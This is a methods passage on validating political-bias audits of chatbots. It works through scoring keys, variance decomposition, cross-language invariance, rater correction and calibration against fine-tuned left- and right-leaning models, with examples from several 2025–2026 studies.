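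X also publishes fewer of the notes that divide raters along this second axis. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5 percent of those closest to the middle of the axis and 11.7 percent of those furthest from it. Adding the axis to X's model wouldn't change this by itself, because X's rule relies on the general helpfulness score, which is low for the divisive notes with or without the second axis. The added axis would show that one group of raters found those notes helpful, and X would then have to decide whether that should count.

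## Tests that separate the model from the instrument

Suppose an auditor scores the same answers from three models with three different keys, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right).

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key 1 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Key 2 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Key 3 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Average of keys 1 and 3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Key 2 adds 0.4 to every score from key 1. This keeps the models' order and the distances between them, but moves B from the left side to the right. Key 3 reverses the order. Averaging keys 1 and 3 gives all three models −0.3, which looks like a shared mild lean to the left, though both keys put A and C far apart.

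*The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) describes a similar problem with averages. A panel of language models rated Middle Eastern political actors on several scales. For one actor that had just replaced one political order with another, the models split into two clusters on "stance toward the regime". Averaging their ratings would have produced "a meaningless midpoint", because the question had no single answer.

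Which claims survive a change of key depends on how the new scores relate to the old ones. In the example, the relation is always

S′ = a + bS

For key 2, a is 0.4 and b is 1; for key 3, a is −0.6 and b is −1. The gap between two models is multiplied by b, and a cancels out. The order of the models therefore stays the same whenever b is positive, but the exact distances stay the same only if b is 1. Every model is guaranteed to stay on its side of the centre only if b is positive and a is zero, because any other value of a moves the centre. A model far enough from the centre can stay on its side even when a is not zero, as A does under key 2.

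Real keys rarely differ this neatly. If an auditor reverses the key for one disputed statement, the change in each model's score depends only on its answer to that statement, and usually no single a and b describes the change for every model. Even if the models stay in the same order, the distances between them may mean little. The psychologist Louis Thurstone similarly noted in *The Measurement of Opinion* (1928) that if researchers know only the rank order of a set of opinions, they can change the gap between any two of them by adding or removing statements.

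### Rescoring the same answers

The easiest test is to keep the answers and rescore them with every key that someone could reasonably defend. With n equally weighted questions, each answered "agree" or "disagree", reversing the key for one question moves the score by 2/n. If model B scored −0.3 on 40 questions, it gave 26 left-coded answers and 14 right-coded ones, and bringing its score to zero takes at least six reversals. B therefore stays on the left if critics dispute only three questions, however those are coded, but its side is uncertain if they dispute ten.

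*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) scored eight models' open-ended replies three ways, by which arguments they covered, which they prioritized and which they elaborated. All eight models fell in the libertarian-left quarter of the political compass under all three scorings, but their order changed. Correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.48 to 0.81. With eight models, a rank correlation below about 0.74 is not statistically significant, so the lowest correlation is poor evidence of a stable order.

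Here the three methods agreed more on the side than on the order, the opposite of what happened with key 2. But they seem to count the same arguments as left-wing and differ only in how much weight they give each one. If so, their agreement on the side doesn't test the value map's choice of which arguments are left-wing.

Even the choice of formula can change which party a model seems to resemble. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. When Barmettler calculated the models' agreement with each party, the left-wing Social Democrats and Greens generally scored highest. But on a map made from the first two principal components of the politicians' answers, the average model was nearest to two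 centrist parties, the Green Liberals and the Centre.

Rescoring can't reveal an assumption that all the keys share. It also can't show how a model would have answered questions the auditor didn't ask.

### Splitting the variation

An auditor who has scored several models with several instruments can calculate how much of the variation comes from each. Every score is the sum of four parts:

Sₘₖ = μ + pₘ + qₖ + (pq)ₘₖ

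μ is the overall average, pₘ is how far model m usually is from it, qₖ is how far instrument k shifts every model, and (pq)ₘₖ is the interaction, which is whatever remains. With keys 1 and 2, the models differ by ±0.3 and the keys by ±0.2, and the interaction is zero. With keys 1 and 3, the models and the keys have no effect on average, and all the variation is in the interaction.

Generalizability theory is the standard method for estimating these parts. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using it with AI raters, explains that a claim about ranking needs to allow only for the interactions, which can change the order. A claim about absolute position must also allow for shifts that affect every model. An audit can therefore be reliable enough to rank models but not to determine which side of the scale they fall on.

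*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) applied this theory to questions about AI welfare. Hung asked eight models about the same 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, using five instruments, and repeated everything five times. The instruments included a choice between two outcomes and a request to name an exchange rate between them. Three models returned too few usable answers, so the main analysis covers the other five.

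Hung found that models differed in which outcomes they preferred, but that 87.6 percent of the variation in these differences depended on the instrument. Noise alone would produce some of that. In simulated data with no instrument effect, the figure averaged 27.8 percent and exceeded 36.5 percent only one time in 20, so most of the effect is probably real.

Repeating the same questions did little to make a model's profile more reliable. The profile's reliability was 0.348, where 1 would mean that a new set of instruments reproduced it exactly. Hung estimates that doubling the repeats would raise this to 0.378, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments, and one instrument used once would give 0.051.

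These figures don't carry over directly to political audits. Hung asked models about their own existence, and their answers on that subject may be less settled than their answers about taxes. Hung also standardised each model's scores within each instrument, which removes uniform shifts like key 2's, so the study can't show whether positions relative to a centre would hold across instruments. On political questions, Barmettler cites Sakhawat and colleagues, who found that differences between models explain over 90 percent of the variation in scores and prompt phrasing less than 2 percent. But rephrasing a prompt usually leaves the scoring key unchanged, whereas Hung changed the whole instrument.

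The method needs more models than many audits include. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied a similar analysis to safety tests on five models and estimated a reliability of 0.251, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. Also, if all the instruments share a questionable coding, its effect can look like a stable property of the models.

### Several traits measured by several methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. Suppose an auditor uses both a questionnaire and essays to score many models' economic and cultural positions. The table shows two invented results.

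| Scores compared across models | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Economic (questionnaire) and economic (essays) | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Economic (questionnaire) and cultural (questionnaire) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Economic (questionnaire) and cultural (essays) | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The highest correlation should be between two measures of the same trait. If it is instead between two scores from the same questionnaire, the scores probably reflect how the model responds to that questionnaire, such as a habit of agreeing with its statements.

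The methods have to be quite different for this to work. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) suggests comparing direct questions with paraphrases and translations, which are useful variations but still similar methods. Hung found that results agreed only when the formats were similar. Asking models to choose between two outcomes and asking them to predict that choice gave almost the same results (a correlation of 0.99). But the choices were almost uncorrelated (0.01) with a format that measured how intense an outcome had to be before the model would give up points to avoid it, and correlated at −0.29 with a version that described the intensity in words.

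A negative correlation like that can mean that the instruments disagree, or that someone scored one of them backwards. Hung had to write the favourable half of the verbal version and couldn't completely rule out an error there. An auditor who finds a reversal like key 3's should check for backwards scoring before interpreting it.

Contreras used this kind of table to compare the chatbot questionnaire with the Big Five. Both relied on self-report, so this test was less demanding than the comparison with people's ratings.

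The correlation between two methods' scores doesn't change if one method adds 0.4 to every score, so it can support a claim about how models rank but not about which side of the midpoint they fall on. Two methods can also agree only because the same people coded both.

### A questionnaire and a ballot

Barmettler also had models vote on 48 Swiss referendums held between 2021 and 2026. Eight models gave enough answers to analyse. Barmettler compared their votes with the recommendations of six parties and calculated, for each model, the correlation between how far right a party stands and how often the model agrees with it. On Smartvote the average correlation was −0.77, so agreement tended to fall the further right a party stood. On the referendums it was +0.34, and most models agreed most often with parties in the centre or centre-right. The correlation rose for all eight models (p = 0.008,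 the lowest value the test can produce with eight).

Barmettler argues that models endorse progressive principles but become more cautious about specific policies. The votes of two models support part of this explanation. Grok voted no on 94 percent of the referendums and Mistral on 83 percent, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. Left-wing parties more often recommended change, so a habit of voting no made these models look less left-wing. But the other six models voted yes about half the time, so that habit can't explain the shift in their results.

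Some models may have memorised the referendum results, which could explain the shift toward the centre. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss public on 47 of the 48 referendums. Barmettler accepts that it may have memorised the outcomes but argues that this wouldn't explain the shift. However, a model that reproduces the outcomes will agree with each party about as often as that party was on the winning side, and in Switzerland the parties near the centre win most often. Barmettler checked whether models matched the public less often on referendums held after their release and found no significant drop, but the two models whose results the paper gives had only eight such referendums each.

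The contrast between abstract and concrete questions is also less clear than the paper suggests. One Smartvote question proposes a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, which is fairly concrete. The Smartvote prompts included arguments for and against, while the main referendum prompts contained only a short summary.

The study is good evidence that the party a model most resembles depends on the instrument, but weaker evidence about whether the models' order does too. The models' Smartvote positions didn't predict whether they voted with the left or the right (a correlation of −0.25), but with only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to +0.55. The models were also so close together on Smartvote that there was little order to preserve.

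### Comparing scores across languages

The first section's equation for measurement invariance is Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ. Distances are comparable between English and French if the loadings (λᵢ) are equal in both languages. Comparing scores also requires equal baselines (αᵢ). French wording that adds 0.4 to every answer has the same effect as key 2.

An auditor can test this by fitting the equation to the answers in both languages and checking whether forcing the numbers to be equal across them makes the fit clearly worse. A simpler method is to take respondents with the same total score and look for questions they answer differently in the two languages.

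Levy Yeyati and colleagues changed the questionnaire and checked which conclusions held, instead of fitting a model of this kind. Before looking at any answers, they flagged ten Political Compass statements whose official Spanish version differed in meaning from the English one. These statements accounted for 17 percent of the movement between the two languages on the economic axis and 22 percent on the social axis. Dropping them didn't change the direction of any of the clearest shifts.

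The researchers then switched to the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test. GPT-3.5's rightward economic shift in Spanish did not appear on this test. GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large moved left in Spanish, but of the three, only Mistral had clearly done so on the Political Compass. Language affected scores on both tests, but most findings about how Spanish affects a particular model did not hold on the second.

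How much language matters also depends on the model. On the referendums in Barmettler's study, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh 97.9 percent of the time, while Mistral did so 50 percent of the time. Mistral voted yes on 17 percent of the proposals in German and 82 percent in Romansh, though it refused to answer 42 percent of the Romansh prompts. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a study by Weeber and colleagues that found very few differences across five Western European languages. This may be partly because the study kept only the six of 15 models that passed its checks for robust answers.

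These tests have trouble identifying the source of a shift that affects every question equally. If the questionnaire moves all the French answers right by 0.4, the data look the same as if the model were more right-wing in French. To tell the two apart, an auditor has to assume that at least some questions work the same way in both languages.

### Raters who shift or stretch the scale

Human raters and AI judges can also use the same scale differently. John Aldrich and Richard McKelvey proposed a correction in 1977, for surveys that ask people to place politicians on a scale:

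αᵢ + βᵢzᵢⱼ = zⱼ + uᵢⱼ

zᵢⱼ is where rater i places item j, zⱼ is the item's position on a common scale, and uᵢⱼ is error. αᵢ corrects the rater's shift and βᵢ corrects the stretch. The method finds the values that bring all the raters' corrected placements as close together as possible. As with ideal points, the analyst has to fix the zero and the unit of the common scale.

Suppose two AI judges rate the same three sample answers from −100 (left) to +100 (right), and the auditor uses the first judge's scale as the common one.

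| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | −60 | 0 | +60 |
| Judge 2 | −20 | +10 | +40 |
| Judge 2, corrected (α = −20, β = 2) | −60 | 0 | +60 |

If judge 2 then gives a new chatbot +5, the corrected score is −10, which places the chatbot slightly left of centre instead of slightly right. A negative β would show that a judge had the scale backwards. The judges need to rate at least three of the same answers, because the correction can be fitted perfectly to any two.

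The correction removes differences between raters but not a bias they share, such as the leftward tilt in how PoliticsBench's judges scored the balanced answer. It also assumes that each rater shifts and stretches the scale the same way for every item, which isn't true of a judge influenced by a chatbot's name.

Anchoring vignettes, which Gary King and colleagues described in 2004, are a related method. People rate themselves and several invented people, each described briefly, on the same scale. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in the ratings of the invented people indicate differences in how respondents use the scale. An auditor could have a model place itself and three invented politicians on a left-right scale in English and again in French. If all four positions are further right in French by the same amount, the model is probably using the scale differently. If only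 its own position moves, its description of itself has changed. This works only if the translations describe the same politicians, and it doesn't correct the scoring key of a test that asks a model to agree or disagree with statements.

### Checking scores against behaviour

A score can pass all these tests and still predict poorly what the model writes for users, as the self-reports in Contreras's study did. Other tests predict behaviour better than these questionnaires. Lin describes a word-association test by Ma and colleagues whose scores correlated above 0.85 with how positive or negative models' writing was, perhaps because the test and the outcome were so similar.

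In a political audit, someone also has to score the model's behaviour. If the auditor codes the model's essays with the same scoring key as the questionnaire, a high correlation between the two scores shows that the model is consistent, but not that the key is right. A better test uses an outcome that doesn't need the key, such as whether the model gives less help to one side in matched pairs of requests, or whether talking to it changes people's opinions.

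### Models trained to hold known positions

People can check a thermometer in ice water because they know the water's temperature. Nobody knows a chatbot's true political position, but an auditor can train one to favour a particular side and see whether its score moves as expected. Such checks rest on a theory, summarised by Lin, that a measure is valid only if the property it measures exists and changes in that property cause changes in the score.

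*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* compared how training on political and neutral text affects models' test scores. The researchers fine-tuned four small models on eight datasets, one political and one neutral for each of four tasks, such as summarising or answering questions. They tested the models with ten prompts and several settings for generating text, which produced 2,693 sets of results. Counting both axes, scores shifted significantly in 24 of 32 comparisons after political training and 26 of 32 after neutral training, which the researchers had expected to leave scores unchanged.

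This is a bad result for the Political Compass, but it doesn't show that the test fails to detect political change. The researchers hadn't predicted which way each political dataset would move the scores, and the count gives small and large shifts equal weight. Neutral training may also have changed how readily the models agreed with statements. That would affect the social axis more, because agreeing with most of its statements moves the score in the same direction. The social score shifted more often than the economic one (28 of 32 comparisons, against 22), which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

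*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning or left-leaning answers, then had an AI judge rate its replies on unrelated topics from 0 to 1. The average rating moved 0.19 to the right after right-leaning training and 0.17 to the left after left-leaning training. OpinionQA scores moved in the same directions, but by only 0.04 and 0.02. Both instruments could therefore detect which way the training had pushed the model.

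They also trained a version on answers meant to be balanced, and it moved to the right. They conclude that balanced economics is right-wing relative to the original model. But someone who thinks the original model was already in the middle could conclude that the answers weren't balanced. The experiment can't show which conclusion is right, because the researchers had to decide what counted as balanced before they began.

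Trained models can also mark the two ends of a scale. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, trained liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model. They collected open-ended replies to 105 statements and estimated each model's position with a method much like the one used to estimate legislators' ideal points. They analysed refusals separately, which mattered because the ordinary GPT-3.5 avoided taking a position 92.6 percent of the time, compared with less than 2 percent for its trained versions.

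Both ordinary models scored between their liberal and conservative versions, and Wachter and colleagues describe them as balanced overall. But a score between two extremes is not necessarily in the middle. GPT-3.5's score is also based on the few replies in which it took a position. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are relative to the trained models they chose.

The three keys show both the appeal of this approach and its weakness. If L and R are the scores of the left-trained and right-trained models, the calibrated score is

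C = 2(S − L)/(R − L) − 1

which puts the left-trained model at −1 and the right-trained one at +1. Suppose they score −0.8 and +0.4 under key 1. Model B, at −0.3, then gets a calibrated score of −0.17. It gets −0.17 under keys 2 and 3 as well, because the trained models shift or reverse along with it. But if the auditor trains the left-wing model harder, so that it scores −1.0 under key 1, B's calibrated score becomes exactly 0. B now looks perfectly neutral, though none of its answers have changed.

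Whoever chooses the training text therefore reintroduces a value map. In the music experiments in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, for example, the researchers treated a preference for country as right-wing and one for pop, indie and hip-hop as left-wing. Six AI judges that couldn't see the labels agreed with the coding of the music answers and test questions 92 percent of the time. That shows the coding is conventional, but the judges may have learned the same convention. An auditor can reduce the problem by using text that each side wrote for itself, as the researchers did with published answers from think tanks, but someone still has to pick the think tanks and decide how strongly to train on each.

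### What an audit should publish

Most of these tests need only the answers and a record of how the auditor scored them. Hung and Barmettler both released their data. For others to rescore an audit, its authors should publish:

- the exact questions, prompts and answer options in every language, with the model versions, dates and settings
- every raw reply, including refusals and replies they couldn't use
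- the full scoring key, with weights, each coder's original labels and the statements they disagreed about
- the instructions for AI judges, and each judge's ratings of a shared set of sample answers
- the formula, the neutral point, and how they counted neutral, missing and refused answers
- the results under each rival key, stating separately whether the order, the distances and the sides hold
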